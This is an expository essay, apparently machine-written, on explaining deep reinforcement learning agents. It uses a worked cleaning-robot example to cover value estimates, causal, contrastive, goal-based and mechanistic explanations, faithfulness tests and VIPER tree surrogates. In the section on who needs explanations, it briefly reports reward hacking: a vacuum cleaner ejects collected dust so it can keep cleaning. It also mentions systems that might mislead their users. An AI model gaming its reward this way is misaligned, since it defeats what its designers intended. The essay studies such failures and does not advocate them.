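# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents: what makes an account of their internal states adequate

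## The agent, its internal quantities and the need to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions, which lets an agent work from camera images or the raw pixels of a video game. Such agents have beaten professional players at Go and controlled the magnets that confine the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor.

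To choose an action, the agent's network computes a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from the list why the agent acted as it did. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to solve this problem. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) gives the field's goal as explaining how learning agents make decisions in sequential settings. The sequential setting is an important difference between this problem and that of explaining an image classifier.

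### Rewards, values and errors

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. The discounted return from step t onward is

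Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The value V of a state and the value Q of an action in a state are both expectations of that return, on the assumption that the agent follows π afterwards:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

V is therefore the average of the Q-values in a state, weighted by how often the policy takes each action.

Take a cleaning robot that stands at a junction, with a discount factor of 0.9. The left route passes a patch of dirt (+0.5) and reaches an exit (+1) one step later. The right route reaches an exit (+1) at once. Either exit ends the run. So

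Q(left) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

Q(right) = 1.0

A robot that always takes the action with the higher Q turns left at the junction, where V = 1.4. If the robot chose between left and right by tossing a fair coin, V would be 1.2, and the advantage, Q − V, would be +0.2 for left and −0.2 for right.

The robot does not start out with these numbers. It has to learn them, and the signal it learns from is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between an old estimate and the one suggested by what just happened:

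δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. A positive δ means that things went better than the estimate. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, uses the same idea for actions. It computes δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′, and then moves Q(s, a) by a fraction of δ.

Suppose all the robot's estimates start at zero and each update closes the whole gap. On the first trip left, the dirt gives δ = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.5, so Q(left) becomes 0.5. One step later the exit gives δ = 1, so the estimated value of the passage beyond the dirt becomes 1. A trip to the right then sets Q(right) to 1.0. The wrong turn now has the higher estimate, 1.0 against 0.5, and a robot that only ever took the higher-valued action would keep going right. This is why learning agents must sometimes try actions that look worse. A second trip left gives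 δ = 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.9, which raises Q(left) to 1.4, and from then on the error is zero. An explanation that quotes the robot's Q-values therefore relies on its estimates at some stage of training, which may be badly wrong.

### What a deep agent holds, and what it leaves behind

A table of Q-values is enough for one junction. With camera images there are far too many states for a table, so a network approximates the values. The deep Q-network, or DQN, takes in a state, outputs a Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the largest. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give its training objective as the average of the squared TD error,

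(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²

over stored experience, where θ stands for the network's weights and θ⁻ for an older copy of them that keeps the target steady.

Other agents use separate networks to choose actions and estimate values. In an actor-critic method, one network, the actor, outputs the action or a probability for each action. Another, the critic, estimates values, which the training procedure uses to determine the direction in which to adjust the actor. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro, 2025) uses a typical set-up in its experiments, with one actor, two critics and a delayed copy of each critic, all with two hidden layers of 256 units. Only the actor runs after training. The TD error is normally not computed then either, since it requires a reward and a value estimate for the next state, and an agent that has stopped learning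 needs neither.

The cause of an agent's behaviour can lie in a part that no longer exists after training. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), the critic received the true state of the thrusters during training, including faults, but the actor never did. A simple actor without memory scored 66.4 per cent on one fault setting, against 4.8 per cent for the same architecture trained with an ordinary critic. Someone who inspected only the deployed actor would find no input for faults, and would have to look at the training to learn why it copes with them.

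Agents that see only part of their surroundings have another internal quantity, a memory, which a recurrent network updates after every action and observation. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, study what happens when one memory state stands for two different beliefs about the world. If the cleaning robot has already cleaned the left passage, the view from the junction may look the same, but Q(left) is now only 0.9 and right is the better turn. If the robot's memory does not separate this case from the one where the passage has not been cleaned, and it meets both equally often, its estimate of Q(left) will settle at the average, 1.15, and it will go left every time. Lambrechts and colleagues prove, for linear approximators but not for deep networks, that a critic with access to the true state removes the error terms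 that arise when memory merges beliefs in this way.

None of these quantities can be interpreted on its own, though the reasons differ. A Q-value is at least a prediction, but it combines all expected future reward into one number, so 1.4 could mean dirt followed by an exit or a single reward of 1.4. Its scale may also not match the game's score. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) note in *Graying the black box* that DQN training clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so in the submarine game Seaquest a 20-point hit and a 1,000-point rescue both count as 1. The estimate also depends on engineering choices unrelated to the task. When Mastikhina and colleagues shrank the actor, in some runs to 1 per cent of its weights, the critics' values fell. Their training rule used the lower of the two critics' estimates, and using the mean or maximum instead raised the values again and often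 improved performance.

Action probabilities show how strongly an agent favors each action, but not why. Activations, the outputs of the network's individual units, are even harder to interpret because the units have no labels. Two layers of 256 units already have 65,536 connections between them, and Qing and colleagues call explaining a network parameter by parameter intractable.

### What sequence adds

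A method built for image classifiers will often run on a reinforcement learning agent without modification, since both use a network that takes in features and outputs a choice. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) acknowledge this in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, but list what such a method misses. An agent's states depend on one another, unlike a classifier's inputs, and the causes of an action can lie in the agent's past or in the future it is heading for. Their example is an agent that must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. The useful explanation of why it moved right is that it picked up the blue key some time ago and the blue lock is to the right, which highlighting parts of the current image cannot convey.

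*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) describes an agent's steps as causally linked, since the agent is in its current state only because of what it did in the previous one. The paper adds that chance also plays a part, as when a wheel slips.

Delayed rewards make an agent's choices harder to explain. At the junction, the immediate reward is 1 for turning right and 0.5 for turning left, so turning left makes sense only together with the step that follows. In Seaquest, the same problem extends over minutes of play. Shooting an enemy earns points at once, but rescuing divers earns points only after the player has collected six and brought them to the surface. Zahavy and colleagues report that their agent never collected more than two divers, and that DQN scored about 5,000 points, while human experts reach about 100,000.

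There is also no labelled correct action to compare the agent's choice with, as there is when a classifier calls a cat a dog. Whether the robot should turn left depends on the discount factor. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.4 reduces Q(left) to 0.9 and makes right the better choice. An explanation may therefore have to mention what the agent was trained to value, which is not part of the state.

### Who needs the explanation

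Developers have the most obvious need for explanations, because they must decide whether an agent is fit to release and, when it misbehaves, whether to change the reward, the training or the network. A developer who saw only a high score would miss "reward hacking", where the agent exploits a badly specified reward. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning.

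A teacher corrects the agent while it learns. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a method in which a person, not necessarily an expert, looks at a failure and states which action the agent should have taken and which it must avoid. The agent then retrains. The teacher has to decide which step to correct. With the half-trained robot that keeps turning right, it would help the teacher to know that the robot's estimate for turning left leaves out the exit beyond the dirt.

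An operator watches a finished agent at work and must judge, often quickly, whether to step in. A teammate shares the task and must choose their next move based on the agent's. For example, someone mopping the left passage wants to know whether the robot is about to come through. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, group these uses into debugging, before and after deployment, and teaming, which covers oversight, support and cooperation. They argue that one explanation will not serve everyone, since what helps a researcher find a fault may not help an end user decide how far to trust the system. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), which tested an explanation system with seven developers and seven end users, similarly lists mathematical and abstract explanations among the pitfalls of earlier methods because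 they demand too much effort from end users.

### Kinds of explanation and ways to judge them

A post-hoc explanation describes an agent that has already been trained. The alternative is to build an agent whose policy people can read directly, for instance as a short list of rules or a decision tree. Making a policy readable can reduce its performance. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a decision tree trained to imitate a deep agent on a Mario game. The tree never matched the agent's performance, and making it deeper increased its reward but also made its decision paths longer and harder to follow. That tree is itself a post-hoc explanation, since it is a surrogate for an agent that remains opaque. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works that fit such surrogates and 54 that learn a readable policy from the start.

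Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for a single decision, such as this robot's left turn at this junction, while a global one describes the whole policy. A global explanation might be that, when there is an immediate exit on the other side, the robot takes the dirty route if that route's exit is no more than six steps past the dirt (0.5 + 0.9⁶ is about 1.03, while 0.5 + 0.9⁷ is about 0.98). This rule covers junctions the robot has yet to meet, so it is easier to get wrong. Saulières adds an intermediate scope, a particular sequence of interactions.

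People can judge any explanation by several standards, and it may meet one but not another. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes the model. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, whether or not it is true. The explanation "It turned left to pick up the dirt" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network in fact responds to the colour of the left-hand wall. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, warns that relying heavily on human ratings can reward persuasiveness. Gyevnar and Towers define actionability as the ability of explanations "to affect or change human behaviour".

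### From Atari to the surveys

Work on explaining deep agents began in earnest around 2016, soon after DQN had learned to play dozens of Atari games. Zahavy and colleagues recorded the 512 activations of a DQN's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states and mapped them so that similar activations lay close together. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, they found clusters in which the agent was digging a tunnel up the left side, and it stayed in those clusters until the tunnel was open. In Seaquest, they found that the agent sometimes shot at the divers it should have rescued, as if they were enemies. These interpretations depended heavily on the researchers, who coloured the map by hand-picked features (ball position, oxygen level) and interpreted the clusters themselves.

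Over the next few years, researchers developed many more methods. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues blurred parts of Atari screens to see which regions affected the agent's choice. Others rewrote policies as small programs, selected an agent's most informative moments to show viewers, or split its reward into named components.

Later surveys have not agreed on how to sort the field. Some borrowed their categories from work on classifiers. Qing and colleagues sort methods by the part of the learning problem they explain: the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. Saulières, whose review of more than 250 papers first circulated in 2025, still finds no consensus. Cheng and colleagues, writing the same year, extend the subject to language models trained by reinforcement learning. Lay users shown highlighted pixels and critical frames must still work out the agent's strategy for themselves,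 so Cheng and colleagues ask for narrative explanations for those users and closer study of the network's internals for developers.

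## What kind of answer explains an action

If a robot turns left at a junction, the question "Why did the robot go left?" has at least four kinds of answer, and all of them can be true at once. A causal answer identifies a factor that would have changed the action if it had been different. For example, the robot would have gone right if there had been no dirt on the left. A contrastive answer gives the relevant difference between the two routes, such as that only the left one has dirt on it. A reasons-based answer is that the robot was trying to collect dirt and had seen some on the left. A mechanistic answer traces the signal from the camera, through the network's units, to the output for "left". Each kind needs different evidence, and most methods for explaining agents provide only one or two of them.

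### What would have changed the action

The philosopher James Woodward made the causal answer precise in a theory called interventionism. X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a deliberate change that can affect Y only through X. When someone cleans the left passage, Q(left) falls to 0.9 and the robot turns right, so the dirt is a cause of the left turn. If repainting the left-hand wall changes nothing, the wall's colour is not a cause of the turn.

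This test fails when an action has two sufficient causes. Suppose that the exit on the right is also locked, so that Q(right) is 0. Without the dirt, the robot still goes left (0.9 against 0). With the dirt back and the exit unlocked, it still goes left (1.4 against 1.0). The robot goes right only if both change, so a tester who changes one thing at a time will conclude that neither the dirt nor the lock mattered. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, whose definition of an "actual cause" is standard in computer science, let the tester unlock the exit first and then check whether removing the dirt changes the action. On their definition, the dirt and the lock are both causes, but the answer now depends on which imaginary circumstances the tester may introduce.

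*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) bases causal explanations for agents on Halpern and Pearl's structural causal models, in which an equation computes each variable from its causes. Its "action influence model" attaches an action to every causal arrow. In a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, building a supply depot raises the number of depots, which affects the size of the agent's army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings it destroys. A complete answer to "why this action?" lists every variable on the path from the action to the reward, while a "minimally complete" answer leaves out the middle ones. For "why not that action?", the program simulates the conditions under which the other action would be best and reports only how they differ from the actual ones. To explain why the agent built supply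 depots and not barracks, the program compared the agent's one depot with a simulated optimum of three. Its explanation was that more depots were desirable because the goal was to destroy more units and buildings.

The program learns the equations by regression while the agent trains, but a person has to draw the causal arrows between variables. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a method that also learns the arrows, although a person must still supply the variables.

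Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people, who watched the agent play and then predicted its next move in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one. The average score was 10.9 out of 16 with the causal explanations, 9.0 with explanations that only named relevant variables, and 8.5 with none. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The causal explanations improved predictions modestly but had no significant effect on trust.

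However, the causal model describes the game, not the network. It can show what a supply depot is good for, but we have to assume that the network builds depots for that reason. The evidence for this assumption is indirect. A simple rule based on the learned equations predicted the agent's next action 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft, but only about 57 per cent of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the model could not handle accurately.

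Counterfactual explanations avoid this gap by querying the policy itself. Gajcin and Dusparic describe how, in supervised learning, they tell a rejected loan applicant what to change in the application to get it accepted. For an agent, the explanation is a similar state in which it would act differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four ways of finding such states for an agent that moves rental bikes between five stations. GANterfactual-RL trains a generative network to turn a state that leads to one action into a state that leads to another. The other three are versions of RACCER, which searches for states the agent could have reached. All four found an explanation for 99 of 100 test states. The generative network took more than half a day to train and then less than a millisecond per explanation, but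 18 per cent of its states were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. RACCER's states were all possible, but each took between 35 seconds and three minutes to find.

A search over states can handle two sufficient causes because it can change the dirt and the lock together. Restricting the search to reachable states may prevent this. If the robot cannot unlock exits, RACCER may never visit the state that would reveal both causes. But one version of RACCER changes the agent's past actions, so it suits cases like the agent with the blue key, which moved right because of something it had picked up long before.

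### Why left and not right

When people ask why something happened, they usually have an alternative in mind. Their question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the alternative, is called the foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, lists this among the main findings that AI researchers had overlooked. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that a good answer cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q.

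The foil determines which causes are worth mentioning. The exit on the left accounts for 0.9 of the 1.4 that the robot expects from turning left, but it doesn't help answer "why left and not right?" because there is also an exit on the right. If the question is why the robot went left instead of standing still, the exit is the main part of the answer. Miller adds that people expect one or two causes and are dissatisfied with statistics alone. For example, "it goes left nine times out of ten" does not explain why the robot went left this time.

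People often leave the foil unstated, so a program has to guess it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method tested on a simulated motorway, which assumes that the foil is the agent's second-best action. COViz forces the agent to take that action once, lets the policy continue for a few more steps, and shows the result next to what the agent really did. At the junction, it would show the robot turning right and leaving. If the person asking had just mopped the left passage and meant "why now, and not when the floor is dry?", the video would be accurate but would not answer the question, and the person might not realise this. The algorithm can accept a foil chosen by the user, but the studies did not test that option. Gajcin and colleagues specified the foil even less precisely in the bike-sharing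 test. Any change of action counted, so a state in which the agent moved seven bikes instead of eight would have qualified as an explanation.

Forcing a single action causes another problem, because the agent may undo it. A car forced to change lanes against its policy can change back a moment later, and the two videos then look almost the same. Amitai and colleagues therefore selected moments when the agent's value estimates for the two outcomes still differed several steps later.

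In the first study, 115 people judged which of two driving habits an agent valued more. They were right 31 per cent of the time after seeing ordinary clips of the agent, 42 per cent with COViz, which contrasts outcomes, 45 per cent with reward decomposition (a chart that splits a Q-value by source of reward) and 64 per cent with both. A contrast between outcomes therefore seems more useful when people can also see what the agent expected to gain. In a second study, with 49 people, the combination again produced the best judgements, but 53 per cent ranked it as their least favourite of the three.

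### What the agent was trying to do

Most people would mention a goal if asked why they went left. The psychologist Bertram Malle studied how people explain everyday behaviour, and *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) summarises his account. People mostly explain intentional behaviour by citing reasons, meaning the beliefs, desires and values that made sense of the action. Sometimes they cite the causal history of those reasons, such as culture or unconscious motives, or factors that allowed the action to succeed. For the robot, the reason would be that it wanted the dirt and believed there was some on the left. The causal history would be that its designers gave a reward of 0.5 for dirt, and an enabling factor would be that its wheels gripped the floor.

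Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, offers a way to attribute beliefs to a machine without first settling what a mind is. He distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one works out what its circuits will do. From the design stance, one follows its program and assumes that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, one asks what the most rational move would be, given the computer's goals and information. An opponent has to use the intentional stance because the other two are far too laborious. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour one can predict and explain in this way, whether or not it "really" has beliefs.

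Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, turned this idea into a procedure that needs only a record of an agent's behaviour. The user first chooses a vocabulary for describing states, such as "holding soup" or "pot empty". The program then counts how often each action and next state follow each described state, which gives a graph. Next, the user proposes a desire d, which consists of a set of states and the action that would fulfil the desire there. The agent's intention in state s is the probability that it will go on to fulfil d:

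I(s) = Σ P(path) × P(fulfilling action | last state of the path)

where the sum runs over all paths from s to a state in which the agent could fulfil the desire. The user also sets a commitment threshold, and the program ascribes an intention only where I(s) reaches it. A high threshold makes the ascribed intentions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

Suppose the cleaning robot turns left on nine of every ten visits to the junction, always reaches the dirt after turning left, and switches on its brush there 19 times out of 20. Its intention to clean is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 at the junction and 0.95 once it has turned left. With a threshold of 0.8, the program can answer that the robot went left because turning left made it more likely to clean the dirt. A proposed desire to reach an exit would not explain the turn, since the robot reaches an exit whichever way it turns.

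The procedure can show that a proposed desire is wrong. In the cooking game Overcooked, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found agents that never performed the action one of the desires called for. The procedure can also make a weak reason sound strong. In one state an agent had a 0.82 intention to serve soup, and the program explained its next action as furthering that desire, though the action was expected to increase the intention by only 0.01. The graph also can't be used to properly answer "why not the other action?" if the agent has rarely or never taken that action, because there are few or no observations of it.

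### A goal that is nowhere in the agent

Explaining an action by reasons is hard when the agent behaves as if it had a goal but has no representation of one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three criteria for saying that activations represent something. The activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network err by inserting the information where it does not belong. If the cleaning robot's network were replaced with a list of instructions to turn left at the junction and then drive forward with the brush on, nothing in the list would represent dirt. Yet "it wants the dirt" would predict the robot's behavior perfectly as long as there was always dirt in the left passage.

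If we remove the dirt, the original robot turns right, as one would expect of an agent that wants dirt and then an exit, while the robot with the list still turns left. A record of ordinary days would not have shown this difference. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a model of the world guides the agent, and derive bounds on what an observer can infer from its past behaviour about its behaviour in new environments.

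Even with experiments, the goal may remain unclear. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a measure that attributes to a mouse the goal of eating cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its movements. They ask whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger, and note that in a maze without cheese no route is better than another for getting some, so searching looks the same as wandering. They conclude that such measures show how well a formal model fits the agent and do not measure goal-directedness objectively. Beliefs raise a similar difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can infer a dog's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what dogs want, but with language models they are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. Someone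 explaining a reinforcement learning agent is somewhat better off because the reward function suggests what the agent might want, though not conclusively, as the Seaquest agent that shot at divers shows.

### Whether agents warrant explanation by reasons

The case for explaining agents by reasons rests on four premises:

1. People explain intentional behaviour mainly by reasons.
2. They treat artificial agents in much the same way, and so expect reasons from them too.
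3. An explanation should take the form in which its audience understands behaviour.
4. The beliefs and goals that the explanation ascribes really do account for what the agent does.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues cite Malle's finding that about three in four explanations of intentional behaviour give reasons. The second premise comes from Maartje de Graaf and Malle. According to Miller, they argue that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation. The third premise holds only for some audiences. Dennett recommends the intentional stance to someone playing against a computer, the design stance to someone redesigning it, and the physical stance to someone repairing it. Being told that the agent wanted the dirt gives little help to a developer who needs to know which part of a network to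 retrain.

The charge of anthropomorphism is an objection to the fourth premise. People readily see purposes where there are none, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that an observer who explains an agent by what a human would have done risks self-deception. If they are right, the second premise counts against explanation by reasons, because an audience that expects reasons will accept false ones too easily. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers a more general version of the charge, that talk of beliefs and goals is only a useful way to describe what are really mechanistic devices.

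Dennett replies that this is "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", which carries over rationality, perception and action from the human case, but no human feelings or tastes. *Can AI systems have free will?* goes further and treats the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system, and perhaps the indispensability of doing so, as good evidence that the system really is an agent. Explaining behaviour by a mechanism also does not rule out explaining it by reasons. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) defines an action as behaviour that has both kinds of explanation, so a mosquito's bite is not an action, because only chemistry and biology explain it.

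These replies need some limit, or they would apply to thermostats too. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes one in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, where he argues that ascribing beliefs and wants is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm adds nothing to saying that it switches on below 20 degrees. But if a robot turns left for dirt, turns right when the passage is clean and drives around a box to reach a new spill, one goal explains behaviour that would otherwise need several separate rules. This seems the best version of the argument. With it, we can test the fourth premise for each agent by changing the agent's circumstances, and the robot with the list of instructions fails that test.

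### The steps inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, asks for more than successful prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it by four conditions that an explanation must meet:

- It is model-level, which means that it concerns the network alone and not the system around it. If a separate safety routine overrode the network and steered the robot left, a model-level explanation would miss the cause.
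- It is ontic, in that it refers to things that really exist in the network. The alternative is an "epistemic" explanation, which may help people predict the network without corresponding to anything inside it.
- It is causal-mechanistic, so it gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. A correlation, a general law or a purpose is not enough.
- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

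A mechanistic answer for the robot might be that brown pixels on the left activate a group of units, which add 0.5 to the output for "left". If this is correct, switching off the units will lower Q(left) to 0.9 and send the robot right, even though the dirt is still there.

None of the methods described so far meets this definition. An intention-aware policy graph gives a purpose and is built without examining the network. The action influence model has a causal chain, but its causal chain describes the game, not the network. A counterfactual state tests the network, but shows only an input and an output, not the steps between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that other kinds of explanation are not mechanistic, without concluding that they are useless.

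A mechanistic explanation works well when an action has two sufficient causes. It would show the dirt raising the output for "left" and, separately, the lock lowering the output for "right". Its weakness is that it has no foil or other guide to what the listener wants to know, so someone has to decide how much detail to leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that this depends on the purpose, since a safety guarantee may require much more precision than a rough intervention.

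### Choosing between explanations

Two explanations can appear to meet the four conditions and still contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite a case in which two research teams studied the same kind of network on the same task and proposed incompatible mechanisms. They therefore collect a set of "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science. These are properties supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true.

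Several of these virtues are probabilities. Accuracy is P(x | E), the probability that explanation E gives to the observations x on which it is based. Fruitfulness is the probability it gives to observations made later. Co-explanation measures how much better E accounts for the observations together than one at a time:

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …) ]

Suppose the robot turns left on two visits. It might toss a fair coin each time, which gives two left turns a probability of 1/4, or it might have a fixed habit, equally likely to be left or right, which gives them a probability of 1/2. Both explanations give each single turn a probability of 1/2, so the coin's co-explanation is log 1 = 0, while the habit's is log 2, or one bit, because only the habit connects the two turns.

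Simplicity can mean the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it. It also enters into a virtue that the physicist David Deutsch calls being hard to vary. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit to it would increase

log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k is a measure of complexity. Suppose the rule "it goes where the dirt is" gives a probability of 0.9 to what the robot did on 99 of 100 visits and 0.1 to what it did on the other. Adding "except on visit 17" to cover the odd case raises that visit's probability to 0.9, a gain of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. But it takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to specify one visit out of 100, so the exception costs more than it gains. The remaining virtues include internal consistency and an appeal to general laws.

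Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. They judge the usual way of tracing circuits in a network to be accurate but poor at fruitfulness and at unifying different behaviours. They rate "compact proofs" more highly. This method turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of the network's performance, and a better explanation yields a tighter guarantee with a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to scale the method to much larger networks. Researchers also have not agreed on how to measure simplicity, so two researchers could apply the same virtues and still rank the same explanations differently.

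## Faithfulness to behaviour and faithfulness to mechanism

Virtues such as simplicity help us choose between explanations only if the explanations fit the agent. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output. They wrote about language-processing models, but their definition also applies to agents, as does their complaint that researchers confuse faithfulness with plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it. A plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst case, because the judge will mistake it for the program's real reasoning.

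Jacovi and Goldberg want to exclude human ratings from tests of faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation was true would already understand the model. They also reject better decisions by users as evidence. Suppose a program highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and will make better decisions, although the highlighting is unrelated to how the model reached its answers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and concludes that pursuing it is an ethical issue.

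Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets someone predict what the model will do in new states. Researchers can measure it by giving people the input and the explanation but not the model, and the StarCraft study by Madumal and colleagues was roughly a test of this kind. A badly false explanation will usually produce bad predictions, so simulatability is some evidence of faithfulness, but an explanation can have either one without the other. The explanation "It wants the dirt" gave correct predictions about the robot that followed a fixed list of instructions, though nothing in the list represented dirt. A printout of all the network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict the agent's turns.

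### Two robots that act alike

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps also match the model's steps. An explanation implies certain intermediate activations sᵢ at each layer i, and they define it as explanatorily faithful over a set of data to the extent that these closely match the model's real activations xᵢ.

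Two imaginary cleaning robots at the junction illustrate the difference. The first looks ahead, using a map to calculate the value of each turn, 1.4 for left and 1.0 for right, and takes the turn with the higher value. The second looks up its action in a stored table, which has one entry for each combination of dirt and unlocked exits. When engineers test every combination, the two robots always make the same turn.

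Most of the explanations discussed so far would be the same for both robots. "Without the dirt, it would have turned right" is true of each. Someone using a policy graph built from their behaviour would ascribe the same intentions to both. Even the true Q-values of the two policies are equal in these conditions, because Q-values depend only on what the robots do and the rewards they receive.

Intervening inside the robots does distinguish them. If an engineer overwrites the first robot's 1.4 with 0.8, it turns right even though the dirt is visible. The second robot has no such number to overwrite. A new environment can also distinguish them. If builders lengthen the left passage so that its exit is seven steps past the dirt, turning left is worth only about 0.98, and the robot that looks ahead turns right. The other robot still turns left because its table has no entry for the length of the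 passage.

This case is a problem for some common tests of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions, so a method that correctly reported planning in one robot and a table in the other would fail. Jacovi and Goldberg make the assumption explicit but leave its merits for others to discuss. The other two assumptions are that similar decisions on similar inputs go with similar reasoning, and that each part of an input contributes independently, which many tests of attributions assume. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since different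 tests make different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

The difference between planning and using a table matters to a developer who wants to change the robot, but not to someone who only wants to predict which way it will turn in a building where engineers have tested it. Suppose that dirt should now be worth 0.05 instead of 0.5. In the robot that plans, the developer changes one number. After that, left is worth 0.95 and the robot turns right. In the robot that uses a table, the developer has to find and rewrite every affected entry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that there are too many possible inputs to list, so an explanation of behaviour alone must either leave some out or lump them together. They would not rely on such an explanation for high-stakes decisions in unfamiliar conditions, especially if the system might be trying to mislead its user.

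### Fitting a tree to a network

Surrogates are the clearest case of explanations that aim at behavioural faithfulness. A widely used method for producing them is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed to turn a trained network into a decision tree. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to several agents at once. VIPER works as follows:

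1. Run the network in the environment and record the states it visits, each with the action the network chooses there.
2. Give each state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), the gap between the value of the state and the value of the worst action in it. Draw a new sample from the records in proportion to these weights.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.
4. Let the tree control the agent and record the states that it reaches. Label each of them with the action the network would have taken, add them to the records and return to step 2.

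After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

The weights make the tree most accurate where a mistake could lose the most reward. At the junction, the weight is 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4. Suppose the robot is at the top of a staircase where V is also 1.4, but one wrong move would end the run with no reward. The weight there is 1.4, so if the robot visits both states equally often, the staircase will appear in the sample 3.5 times as often as the junction. Step 4 is needed because an imperfect copy soon reaches states that the network never visited, and records of the network alone don't show what to do in them. DAgger, an older algorithm, already had this loop but not the weights.

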